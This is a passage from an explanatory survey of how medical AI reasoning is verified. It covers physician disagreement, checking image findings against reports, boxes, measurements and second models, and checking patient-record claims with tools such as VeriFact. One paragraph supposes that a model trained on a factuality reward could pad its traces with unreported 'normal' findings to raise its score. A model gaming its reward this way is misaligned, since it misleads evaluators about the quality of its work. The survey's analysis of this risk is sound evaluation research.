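Agreement also varied by finding, with kappa above 0.7 for nine of the 12 findings but only 0.48 for airspace opacity, a white area in the lung that may be consolidation. S3 concerns the kind of finding on which these radiologists agreed least, even though it reads like a simple observation.

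The largest of these studies, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how models respond in health conversations. For each judgement, a physician decided whether a response met a particular criterion, such as seeking missing context. Physicians judging the same response on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

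### Why the figures can't be ranked

Checking a reasoning step for factual errors is a different task from accepting a whole set of labels, and the cases differ in difficulty, so these numbers don't show that physicians are better at judging reasoning steps than at judging X-rays.

Even a small change in the instructions can affect how often clinicians agree. In *MERLIN-DDx* (2026), clinicians chose the correct diagnoses for hospital admissions from a fixed list. The first two clinicians marked every documented diagnosis that fitted, and they chose exactly the same set in 89.0% of the 236 cases they shared (kappa 0.91). A third marked only the single most likely diagnosis and matched the first clinician exactly in 67.8% of 121 cases. In 80.2% of those 121 cases, everything the third clinician chose was also on the first clinician's list. Some of the apparent disagreement therefore came from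 the instructions, although the two comparisons used partly different cases.

Kappa also depends on how common wrong steps are. If two physicians each mark 22% of steps wrong, as in the MedThinkVQA sample, they will agree on about 66% of steps by chance. The 84.7% agreement in MedPRMBench would then give a kappa of about 0.55 instead of 0.69.

The HealthBench figure is raw agreement, not a kappa. Its physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so they would have agreed in about 65% of cases by chance. The kappa is therefore roughly 0.36.

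### What disagreement does to a score

In the invented trace, a physician who rejects only S4 marks five of the six steps correct (83%), while a colleague who also rejects S6 marks four correct (67%). Over hundreds of traces, such differences partly average out, but not if one physician is consistently stricter or if the same few people wrote the reference. A gap of two or three points between models could then depend on who marked the traces.

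Researchers often remove cases on which experts disagree. Wei and colleagues kept only the 381 X-rays for which at least two of the three radiologists fully accepted the labels, and chose their final 200 from those. This makes the answer key more reliable, but a model's score then measures its performance on X-rays on which most of the experts agreed, and hospitals will also have many on which experts disagree.

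A dataset could also preserve the disagreement by recording that seven of ten physicians accepted S6, instead of recording S6 as correct. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this approach because graders could then distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. REVEAL-CXR does this to a limited extent by recording whether two or all three radiologists fully accepted the labels.

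Medical schools use a version of this idea in the Script Concordance Test. A student receives a case and a new piece of information, then rates how much it raises or lowers the likelihood of a diagnosis. Under the usual scoring, the most common answer among a panel of experts gets full credit, and less common answers get partial credit. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 such questions. The models gave extreme ratings too often and rarely rated the new information as making no difference.

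It is better to remove some disagreement among graders than to model it. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. When the medical question itself was ambiguous, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty. This suggests that graders should get the full record, including dates, before anyone treats their disagreement as a difference of medical opinion.

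Better information would probably not remove most of the disagreement, though, since these categories explained only about 3% of its variation. Excluding a few unusually strict or lenient physicians probably wouldn't either, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians' inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, they repeated their first verdict only 53% of the time.

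Recording the spread of opinion also takes more graders than most studies have. About 94% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two graders, and a one-to-one split doesn't show which view is the minority. Extra graders are probably most useful for inference steps like S6 and disputed image findings like S3. A vote could mislead on S4, because if two of three physicians miss the date, the majority will accept a false step, so someone should check the entry.

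## Checking what the model says it sees

When physicians reviewed MedThinkVQA traces for Yao and colleagues, most of the wrong steps they found involved misread images. A checker can compare the invented trace's three image steps, S1 to S3, with the radiologist's report, a region an expert marked on the image, a measurement, or a second AI model's findings from the same image.

A second model will give a verdict on all three steps, but it can misread the image too. The other methods leave gaps:

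| Check against | S1: enlarged heart, ratio 0.58 | S2: blunted right angle | S3: no consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | Can settle the enlargement, but rarely the number | Can settle it if the report mentions fluid on the right | Often no mention either way |
| Marked region | Shows whether the model found the heart | Shows whether the model found the right corner | Nothing to mark |
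| Measurement | Can settle both parts | No standard measurement | No standard measurement |

### Against the radiologist's report

This check is the easiest to run because it can use routine reports. *ChestX-Reasoner* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses such reports to build both a model and a benchmark.

GPT-4o started from the impression, the part of a report that gives the radiologist's conclusion, and turned it into a question with a known answer. It then listed the observations a reader would need to answer the question, looked each one up in the report, and joined the results into a chain of reasoning. If the report didn't mention an observation, GPT-4o recorded it as normal, on the assumption that physicians "do not miss abnormal findings in their reports".

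The method produced about 59,000 questions with 301,000 reasoning steps. Radiologists compared the test examples with the images and reports and rated the examples 7.25 to 7.97 on average, on a scale from -10 to 10.

To score a new trace, GPT-4o reduces it to short findings such as "no enlarged heart". It then looks for matches in the original report and in the mined reasoning, which serves as the reference. Let M be the set of findings in the model's trace, P those in the report and G those in the reference. Vertical bars give the number of findings in a set, and ∩ means the findings that two sets share. The score has three parts:

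- Factuality = |M ∩ P| / |M|, the share of the model's findings that match the report.
- Completeness = |M ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the reference's findings that the model mentioned.
- Effectiveness = |M ∩ G| / |M|, the share of the model's findings that also appear in the reference, which is meant to penalise irrelevant steps.

The overall score, RadRScore, is the average of the three. For factuality, a finding that the report doesn't mention counts as true if it describes something normal.

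Suppose the report on the invented patient and the reference both list an enlarged heart, a right pleural effusion and vascular congestion (swollen-looking blood vessels in the lungs). S1 matches the first finding, and S2 matches the second if GPT-4o treats blunting as a sign of fluid. S3 matches none of them, since the radiologist didn't mention consolidation, but it counts as true because it describes a normal lung.

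Factuality is therefore 3/3. Completeness is 2/3, because the model missed the congestion, and effectiveness is 2/3, because the reference doesn't mention consolidation. The score is the average of the three, 0.78. Without the special rule, factuality would also be 2/3 and the score would be 0.67.

None of this tests the number in S1. GPT-4o reduces the step to "enlarged heart", so ratios of 0.58 and 0.75 get the same mark.

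### What a report's silence proves

It makes sense to have a rule for findings that the report doesn't mention, because a model would otherwise lose marks for true statements whenever the radiologist was brief. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, points out that radiologists often leave normal findings unstated. According to *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), some radiologists describe every normal and abnormal finding, while others list only the few that are likely to matter for the patient.

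But a report can omit a finding that is present. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists reread chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection and compared their readings with the original reports.

| Finding | Present on the image when the report was silent | Missing from the report when present on the image |
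|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 195 (7%) | 14 of 32 (44%) |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | 21 of 213 (10%) | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 81 (20%) | 16 of 142 (11%) |

These figures may be a little high, because Kobayashi and colleagues counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it probable. They didn't study consolidation, so the middle column gives only a rough idea of how often silence would mislead a checker about S3. Even if S3 were false, the rule would pass it and the trace would score 0.78.

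The rule also penalizes a model that notices something the radiologist left out, because an unreported abnormality counts as false. A model that spotted all 32 enlarged hearts could lose marks for 14 of them. The radiologists may have had good reasons for these omissions. If a doctor in intensive care orders an X-ray to check the position of a tube, the radiologist may not mention a mildly enlarged heart, and GPT-4o would then write "normal heart" into the reference.

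This is hard to correct with a single adjustment. Kobayashi and colleagues tried a training method that treats unmentioned findings as unknown and assumes that radiologists omit them at random. For enlarged hearts, the correction recovered no more of the omitted cases than the same training without it. A statistical test suggested that this was because the images with unreported enlarged hearts differed systematically from those with reported ones.

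A scorer could instead give S3 a third verdict, "can't be determined from the report", and publish how many steps received it. In the invented trace, one in three image steps would receive it, and a reader would probably want to know that before trusting the 0.78.

The rule could also encourage a model to pad its traces during training. Fan, Liang and colleagues used factuality as a reward when they trained ChestX-Reasoner. Suppose a trace has one true finding and one false one, so its factuality is 1/2. If the model adds "no fracture" and "no rib lesion", and the report mentions neither, factuality rises to 3/4. This padding would lower effectiveness in the benchmark, but effectiveness wasn't part of the training reward. ChestX-Reasoner doesn't seem to have padded its traces much, since its effectiveness was slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

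In the 2025 results, ChestX-Reasoner had a RadRScore of 0.531, compared with 0.472 for GPT-4o and 0.349 for the model it was trained from. Developers have since replaced all the general models in that comparison, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the lead over GPT-4o came from factuality, the part of the score that ChestX-Reasoner was rewarded for raising during training. That reward may have made little difference, because in a separate comparison, training without it lowered the overall score only from 0.525 to 0.512.

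ChestX-Reasoner scored lowest on completeness, with scores from 0.24 to 0.52 across five question types. On most of them, it left out more than half of what the reference contained.

### Against a marked region

An expert can draw a box around the part of an image that supports a finding, and a checker can then test whether the model points to the same place. For *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), three doctors drew these boxes on 12,000 slices of brain MRI scans from people with and without dementia. They also described what each box showed, graded any shrinkage on standard scales, and agreed on the final annotations. The dataset took about 2,100 hours of expert work.

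The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an expert draws a box of 10 by 10 units around the right costophrenic angle, and the model draws one of the same size but 5 units too far left. The boxes share 50 square units and together cover 150, so the score is 0.33. If the model's box is also 5 units too high, the shared area falls to 25, the total rises to 175, and the score drops to 0.14.

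A model can score low even when its box is in the right place. If the expert's box has an area of 100, a 20 by 20 box that contains all of it scores only 100/400, or 0.25. This matters most for small findings, where a small extra margin can make the box several times too large.

ExGra-Med, a medical vision-language model, had an average overlap of 0.25 when Le-Duc and colleagues trained it on the doctors' annotations, and 0.04 when they trained it on boxes and reasoning written by GPT-4.1. The doctors' annotations gave much better results, but all 12,000 slices come from only 64 patients, nine of whom make up the test set. Many slices from one brain provide less evidence than the same number from different people.

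More capable general models also have trouble with this. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) tested four leading general models, two medical ones and a program built to locate objects. Their average overlaps ranged from 0.05 to 0.24, and the highest was only slightly above the result of putting a box in the centre of every image.

A model can box the right area and still misread it. Le-Duc and colleagues gave ExGra-Med the doctors' boxes at test time, and its accuracy at classifying dementia rose by only about 2 percentage points, from 60%. Adding the doctors' descriptions of the boxed areas raised accuracy to 99%. The descriptions may nearly reveal the category, as the expert summaries in MedThinkVQA did. Still, the small gain from the boxes alone shows that locating the right area was not the model's main problem. In the running case, a model could put its box exactly on the costophrenic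 angle and call a blunted corner sharp.

Training with boxes may also help for reasons other than the boxes' position. Le-Duc and colleagues trained ExGra-Med once with boxes taken from other images and once with no boxes. It reached 60% with the right boxes, 55% with the wrong ones and 44% with none. Most of the benefit seems to have come from something other than location, because even the wrong boxes raised the score by 11 points. The right boxes added another 5, which supports the researchers' conclusion that accurate boxes matter. With nine test patients, some of these differences could be due to chance.

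Marked regions are least useful for steps like S3, "no consolidation". The evidence for that step is that both lungs look clear, so there is no particular spot to mark. A checker could ask whether the model examined all of both lungs, but a box around both would match almost any chest X-ray.

### Against a measurement

S1 includes a number, so a checker can measure the heart and compare the result. *CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) automated this for chest X-rays. Its software outlines the heart and lungs using a segmentation model, which labels the pixels belonging to each part of the body. It then finds the widest points, calculates the ratio and applies the usual limit of 0.5.

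Suppose the invented patient's heart is 1,160 pixels across at its widest and the inside of the chest is 2,000. The ratio is 1,160/2,000, or 0.58, so S1 passes. The calculation doesn't require the size of a pixel in millimetres, because the unit cancels out. If the software misplaced each edge of the heart by 20 pixels, the ratio would still be between 0.56 and 0.60. The same error would matter more for a heart 1,020 pixels wide, because the ratio could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.53, on either side of the limit.

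The 0.5 limit applies to posteroanterior X-rays, in which the beam passes from the patient's back to the front. When patients are too ill to stand, staff often take the image from the front, which makes the heart look larger. S1 omits the view. If this breathless patient was X-rayed in bed, 0.58 could be an accurate measurement but weaker evidence of an enlarged heart than it seems.

CXReasonBench also tests whether vision-language models can go through these steps themselves. Its 1,200 cases are divided equally among 12 tasks, such as judging heart size or whether the windpipe is off-centre. For heart size, the model first answers whether the heart is enlarged. It then has to choose the right criterion, pick out the relevant structures, select a range for the ratio (such as 0.50 to 0.52) and make a final decision, and the test ends if it gets any answer wrong.

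The best of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got through an average of about two of the four stages and completed the whole sequence in roughly 17% of cases. (Lee and colleagues adjusted their percentages for the number of attempts.) When it reached the last stage and had to restate its calculated value, the value fell within the range it had chosen earlier only about 68% of the time. It completed 56% of cases when Lee and colleagues labelled the landmarks, supplied coordinates and explained the calculation, but none when it then had to apply the method to new cases without this help. The new cases were ones it had previously failed or declined to answer, so they were probably harder than average.

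Lee and colleagues conclude that the models often judge by eye instead of measuring. If so, a figure like 0.58 may be a plausible number that the model attached to its impression of a large heart. A doctor reading the trace can't tell whether the model measured anything. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) argues that diagnostic systems should show their evidence on the image itself, because it is hard to verify from text alone how a conclusion follows from the X-ray. For S1, this evidence could be two lines showing where the model measured the heart and the chest.

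The main limitation is that this method can measure few findings. Lee and colleagues excluded fluid around the lungs and white patches within them, because the software works from the outlines of normal structures and doctors have no standard measurements for many such findings. The method therefore cannot check S2 or S3. The software also discards images on which its outlines look unreliable, so models are tested on X-rays that are easier than average to measure.

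### By a second model

A second model can check findings against the image even when nobody has reported, marked or measured them. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this called explicit visual premise verification. It aims to separate errors in reading the image from errors in reasoning about it, which an ordinary step score combines.

For each step, the model being checked must state which visual fact the step depends on, if any. A separate model, which sees the image and the question but not the answer, lists the facts it finds. A matching program then gives each claimed fact a support value from 0 to 1, and combines these values into one reliability score using a geometric mean. (For three values, this means multiplying them and taking the cube root.)

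Suppose the second model scores S1 and S2 at 0.9 each, but detects a white patch in the lung and scores S3 at only 0.05. The ordinary average would be 0.62, but the geometric mean is 0.34 because one very low value reduces it sharply. Wang and colleagues chose the geometric mean for this sensitivity, since a single misreading can ruin an entire solution.

They then use the reliability score to shrink the marks of steps that depend on the image. A process reward model or another judge first gives each step a mark R between -1 and 1. For an image-dependent step, the final mark is

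R × 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r − τ)))

where r is the reliability score, τ is the level of reliability required, and β controls how sharply the mark changes around that level. With invented settings of τ = 0.5 and β = 10, a reliability of 0.34 turns a mark of 0.8 into about 0.14. A reliability of 0.9 would leave it at about 0.79.

A mark near zero therefore means that the judge's opinion can't be trusted, because the model may have misread the image. A clearly negative mark on a step with well-supported visual facts points to bad reasoning. The method is crude in giving each trace only one reliability score, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, S1 and S2 would also lose most of their marks because of the doubt about S3.

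Wang and colleagues tested the method outside medicine, mainly on mathematics problems with diagrams. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct steps and wrong ones. The method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 67.1 to 68.6 and that of the open model Qwen3-VL-235B from 58.5 to 65.5. The judges also received the second model's list of facts, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra information rather than from the adjusted marks.

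The list helps only if it is accurate. The step-scoring model that Wang and colleagues trained scored 67.5 with the list, 62.1 without it, and 59.8 when they scrambled the relationships between the facts. A second model that misreads the image can therefore be worse than no second model. This is a concern in medicine because a faint patch on an X-ray is harder to read than a labelled triangle, and two models trained on similar images may make the same mistake.

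The second model may also inherit the omissions in radiologists' reports. *CheXPoT* (2026) uses an image classifier to check AI-written chest X-ray reports. A program extracted the classifier's training labels from the radiologists' reports in CheXpert Plus, which contains about 223,000 X-rays. If radiologists tended to leave out mildly enlarged hearts, the classifier may have learned to overlook them. Tests that use the same kind of labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

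Unmentioned findings also cause problems when one model passes its findings to another. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) split report checking between two models. The first uses the X-ray to fill in a checklist of 12 findings, without access to the sentence being checked. The second receives the checklist and the sentence, but not the image, and determines whether the checklist supports the sentence.

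The first model often left findings out. When a true statement such as "no pleural effusion" was about an omitted finding, Gemma-3-4B accepted it 1% of the time, MedGemma 79% and Phi-4-mini 97%. S3 could therefore pass or fail with the same checklist, depending on which of these models did the checking.

Vosoughi and colleagues also tried recording every unmentioned finding as absent, a variant of the ChestX-Reasoner rule. All the checking models except Gemma-3-4B then accepted at least 97% of the true statements that a finding was absent, but also 90% to 98% of the false ones.

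Overall, the two-model system was not very good at telling images apart. Vosoughi and colleagues tested it on pairs of X-rays for which a sentence was true of one and false of the other. They used a score on which 0 means ignoring the image and 100 is perfect. With a simple rule reading the checklists, the system scored about 3 before training and 16 after. They took their labels from reports, so some apparent mistakes may have been correct readings that the radiologist didn't write down.

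### When writing out the reasoning makes the answer worse

If a model misreads an image, reasoning in writing may not help it correct the mistake. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five medical image benchmarks, using one prompt that asked for a single word or phrase and another that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The direct answers were more accurate in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. When the models reasoned first, each model's average accuracy fell, by between 1.4 points (Grok 4 Fast) and 14.3 points (Hulu-Med, a medical model). Gemini 3 Flash fell from 72.1% to 67.0%.

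This doesn't seem to be a general weakness of written reasoning, since Qwen3-VL did better with it on non-medical images. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model first describes the image and then relies more and more on that description. If it starts by describing a normal lung as cloudy, the later steps will build on that mistake. When they blurred the images, accuracy fell faster with written reasoning than with direct answers, which supports this explanation.

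Reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy on medical images. Yao and colleagues found that it usually raised accuracy on MedThinkVQA by about 5 to 7 points. Reasoning may help more with that benchmark's multi-image cases than with a short question about one image. Yao and colleagues also compared thinking and non-thinking versions of models, whereas Wu and colleagues changed the prompt. Some of the drop in Wu and colleagues' study could come from the answer format, since a one-word reply is easier to mark against a one-word key.

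Wu and colleagues then tried helping the models to see. On SLAKE, the only one of their benchmarks with marked regions, they gave the models the coordinates of the relevant region, a description of the image written by a stronger model, or both. These are the accuracies for three of the four models they tested:

| Model | Direct answer, no help | Reasoning, no help | Reasoning with region | Reasoning with region and description |
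|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 68.7% | 75.7% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 75.8% | 82.8% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 77.9% |

Pointing to the region raised these models' accuracy by 7 to 9 points when they reasoned before answering, but by at most 4 points when they answered directly. Hulu-Med's direct answers didn't improve. Wrong regions and descriptions made the reasoning worse, so the models were using the information they were given.

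Wu and colleagues report that with both kinds of help, reasoning scored 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than direct answering for three of the four models. These margins are so small that it is safer to say reasoning caught up. For Hulu-Med, the fourth model, direct answering with the same help still scored more than 10 points higher.

Other studies find that showing a model where to look helps, though the size of the benefit may depend on how it is done. *CheXthought* (2026) collected reasoning and records of visual attention from 501 radiologists in 71 countries. When models received the attention data as a hint, they recovered findings they had missed and invented fewer. In S-Chain, ExGra-Med reached 62% accuracy when given the correct boxes as coordinates in the text, and a version with the boxes drawn on the image reached 73%.

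In all of these experiments, the correct region came from people or from an existing dataset. A model working alone would have to find the region itself, and current models are poor at this. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* suggests that some of the problem comes from training. After training on answers alone, a model produced no usable boxes in 418 attempts. Adding a small amount of training on marked regions raised its average overlap to 0.36, higher than any of the untrained models, without making its answers less accurate.

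## Checking what the model says the record contains

When checking a record step, a checker can find the right words in the wrong entry, because a patient's record can hold years of notes and results from many people. This can make a record step harder to check than it may seem, even though its evidence, unlike that for an image step, is already in words and numbers.

### A procedure, applied to S4

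The checker isolates a single claim, retrieves every relevant passage in the record, and compares the claim with those passages on six points.

| Point | Example of a mistake | S4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Treating "mother had heart failure" as the patient's own history | Pass |
| Date | Presenting an old result as new | Fail, since the result is two years old |
| Value | Reading 90 as 900 | Pass |
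| Unit | Confusing pg/mL with pmol/L (900 pg/mL of BNP is about 260 pmol/L) | Pass |
| Negation | Finding "heart failure" inside "no history of heart failure" | Nothing to check |
| Who stated it | Treating a patient's recollection as a laboratory result | Pass, since the laboratory entered it |

A text match for "900" checks only the value, so it would pass S4.

The last point in the table also covers statements that the model attributes to someone who never made them. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, reviewers who saw a claim such as "patient reported current homelessness" had to check whether it came from the notes or was a guess based on demographic data.

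The checker then labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not found. S4 is contradicted, but the checker has to search the whole record to find this. If it searches only this admission, it will find no BNP result and label the claim "not found". A doctor might then look for a missing result instead of learning from a "contradicted" label that the 900 is old and that the patient may need a new test.

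### VeriFact

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this procedure for summaries of hospital stays. It splits both the summary and the patient's notes into sentences or single claims. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 related facts from the notes. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then compares the statement with those facts and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". "Not supported" covers both contradicted and partly true statements.

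The VeriFact study tested the system on 100 patients from a public collection of intensive care records. Each patient had one summary written by a doctor and one by a language model. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling about 13,000 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the answer key.

On the AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the key for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of single claims. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of 93.2% for the version later published in *NEJM AI*.

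Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this than the average clinician. Their comparison favours VeriFact because they measured it against the clinicians' majority vote but measured the clinicians against each other. A majority vote contains fewer stray mistakes than one person's labels, so it is easier to agree with. Their figures imply that a typical clinician matched the majority on about 92% of sentences and 94% of single claims, although each clinician's own vote counted towards that majority. VeriFact therefore seems about as good as one clinician on sentences and may be somewhat worse on single claims.

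Clinicians agreed much less about possible errors. When at least one clinician had labelled an individual claim in an AI-written summary "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs agrees, which counts as 33%, so all three must rarely have agreed that a claim was unsupported. The high overall figures come mostly from claims that were clearly true.

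VeriFact can also label a claim "supported" when the record doesn't support it. One such claim was that a patient's altered mental state came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. A nurse had recorded that he took the Ambien, but two doctors' notes attributed his condition to an infection. One of those notes added that his pain medication might have contributed. VeriFact based its verdict on the nurse's note, which doesn't mention a cause.

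Other mistakes arise when a model splits the text. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and several conditions the tests had not found. From part of this, Llama claimed that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, an area such a scan can't examine. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that models vary considerably at this task. Gemini produced accurate and relevant facts from clinical notes, while Llama-3 produced fewer and was inconsistent.

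### Why date errors get through

VeriFact might well pass S4. Chung and colleagues listed the retrieved facts with and without the dates of the notes, and neither format was consistently better. They concluded that the judge model was insensitive to dates. The set-up that scored 92.7% on sentences didn't show the judge model the notes' dates.

Restricting the search to the current admission would keep the old BNP out, but it would cause other mistakes. In the best set-up for single claims, this restriction lowered agreement from 88.8% to 83.6%, probably because summaries also mention a patient's earlier history.

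*CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that builds timelines from mental health notes, provides more direct evidence that AI judges miss date errors. Across 52 notes, human reviewers found 175 cases in which the timeline tied a medication from before the admission, or a fact such as the patient's demographics, too precisely to the admission itself, and an AI judge missed 169 of them. The judge's total count of time errors was still close to the reviewers' (602 and 608). S4 is similar to the errors the judge missed.

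A database query is probably a safer way to check laboratory results than a language model's judgement. *DOSSIER: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records while Preserving Patient Privacy* describes a system that converts a claim into such a query. For S4, the query would request this patient's BNP results since the day of admission and return nothing. A doctor can inspect the returned rows without knowing the query language. Such queries work less well for facts that appear only in free-text notes.

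A checker also needs a rule for how closely dates must match. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), which compares notes with the tables in a patient's record, accepts a value that is medically consistent with the table. But if the note gives a full date, the table must show the event on that exact date. S4 gives only "this admission", so a checker would first have to look up when the admission began.

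### Calculations from record values

Some steps calculate a result from values in the record. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) re-examined MedCalc-Bench, a set of such problems based on 55 medical calculators for quantities such as kidney function. The original benchmark checked only whether the final number was within 5% of the right one.

Wang, Xia and colleagues removed 108 faulty problems, leaving 940. They then had a language model separately check the formula, the values taken from the patient's note, the arithmetic and the final answer. A solution had to pass all four checks. Under this system, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

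In one problem, a patient had a blood sodium of 127 mmol/L and a glucose of 527 mg/dL. Very high glucose draws water into the bloodstream and dilutes the sodium, so doctors calculate a corrected value:

127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2

The model used the wrong coefficient and left out the subtraction:

127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4

The model had copied both values correctly, and its arithmetic was right. The original benchmark passed the answer because it accepted anything from 130.4 to 144.1. That range is too wide to be useful because it includes both normal sodium levels and abnormally low ones, which are those below about 135.

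Hidden mistakes like this may not explain the whole drop in GPT-4o's score, because Wang, Xia and colleagues also marked the final number more strictly.

Errors in extracting values from the note were among the hardest to fix. When Llama 3.1 8B was given formulas and used Python code to calculate, formula errors fell by 78% and arithmetic errors by 83%, but extraction errors fell by only 21%. Extraction errors include using yesterday's blood test instead of today's, which is close to what happened in S4.

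Extraction was also where the checking model agreed least with medical experts (78.3%, compared with 84.8% between experts). This comparison used only 46 problems. Models newer than these probably make fewer mistakes.

### When the record itself is misleading

A step can match the record and still be false. Doctors sometimes copy outdated text from earlier notes into new ones, and VeriFact treats everything in the notes as true. Chung and colleagues warn that an error can remain in old notes even after a doctor corrects it in a newer one.

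Copying could also make the date check on S4 fail. VeriFact gives each fact the date of the note it came from, so if a doctor had copied "BNP 900" into this week's admission note, the two-year-old result would appear with this week's date. To catch this, a checker has to trace the number back to the laboratory entry and use the date of the blood sample. Copies can also make a result look well confirmed. VeriFact removes exact duplicates, but five slightly reworded copies would still look like five sources.

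When the record has gaps, "not found" can mean that nobody did the test, that another hospital has the result, or that the model invented the result. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the VeriFact data, lists notes from emergency departments, outpatient clinics and ordinary wards among those missing. The doctors who wrote the original summaries therefore knew things that the available notes didn't contain.

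VeriFact matched the answer key on only 65% of single claims from those doctors' summaries. Agreement rose to 79% when Chung and colleagues merged "not supported" and "not addressed" into one label. Much of the difficulty was therefore in distinguishing claims that conflict with the record from claims that the record doesn't cover.

Record checks can also miss omissions. If the invented patient's record mentioned a fever, pneumonia would be more likely, but checking S4 would not reveal the omission. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* addresses omissions by having clinicians list the key facts in advance. Several language models then vote on whether a summary includes each fact. Their verdicts agreed well with a seven-physician panel's (a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert).

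### Too much evidence, and evidence that conflicts

Accurate evidence can also make a diagnosis worse. In *ActiveMedAgent*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to choose which evidence a vision-language model sees next and when the model should stop and answer. In 175 test cases, the model was right with the selected evidence but wrong when given all the available evidence.

In one of these cases, GPT-4o-mini ranked the correct eye diagnosis first when given clinical measurements and some hints about biomarkers. When given all four types of evidence, including retinal scans, it ranked that diagnosis fourth. The correct answer was a list of eye findings, so the hints may have nearly revealed it.

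The 175 cases alone don't show that less evidence is better, because extra evidence may have corrected the diagnosis in other cases. But Ma and colleagues report that their trained controller did better on all three benchmarks they used than supplying all the evidence did. A model could therefore reach a wrong diagnosis even if every record step in its trace passed.

More evidence did help VeriFact, whose agreement on single claims rose from 70.9% with five retrieved facts to 88.8% with 50. Irrelevant facts probably interfere less when a system has only one specific claim to check.

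Sources can also contradict each other. Suppose the invented patient's admission note reads "no pleural effusion", while the X-ray shows a blunted right costophrenic angle. S2 would then be correct about the image but conflict with the note.

One response is to check whether the sources agree before the model answers. Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models*, gave a model chest X-rays, the radiologists' reports, and measurements computed from the images. The model produced an average of 1.14 hallucinated keywords per case with the image alone and 0.28 with all three inputs.

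The model probably improved mainly because it could read the report, so any mistake in the report could pass into its answer. Khan and colleagues credit agreement between sources, but the model did slightly better, at 0.25, with the image and report alone than with the extra measurements added.

*MedTRACE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles conflicts more explicitly. The system labels each piece of evidence as supporting a possible diagnosis, contradicting it, or insufficient to judge it, then adjusts the probability of that diagnosis. It refers a case to a person if strong contradictions remain, its confidence is low, or it reaches its limit on reasoning rounds.

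Lu and colleagues measured how often a system both gave a wrong diagnosis and chose evidence that didn't match what experts had marked. MedTRACE's rate was 8.3%, compared with 11.5% for CARE, the strongest competing system. MedTRACE also referred fewer cases to people (12.6% against 14.8%).

These tests used far less text than a full patient record, though. Lu and colleagues cut the text off at 512 tokens, or about 380 words, which is roughly the length of one average note in the VeriFact data. A typical patient in that data had 25 notes. In the running case, the laboratory entry with the true date of the BNP test could easily fall outside those 380 words.

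## Checking whether the diagnosis follows from the findings

Even if every image step and record step in a trace is true, the diagnosis may not follow from them. In the invented trace, S5 is the inference from the findings to heart failure, and S6 is the inference that pneumonia is unlikely because there is no consolidation. A checker can judge these steps using medical knowledge from documents it looks up, a rubric designed by clinicians, or a set of logical rules. The choice of source matters because the same step can pass one check and fail another.

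### Looking up the medical knowledge

In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model that reads medical documents before it scores a step. They wanted to avoid the usual automatic labels, which depend on whether a model reaches the right answer from that step. On a hard question, a model may start from a sound first step and still never reach the right answer, so that step is labeled wrong.

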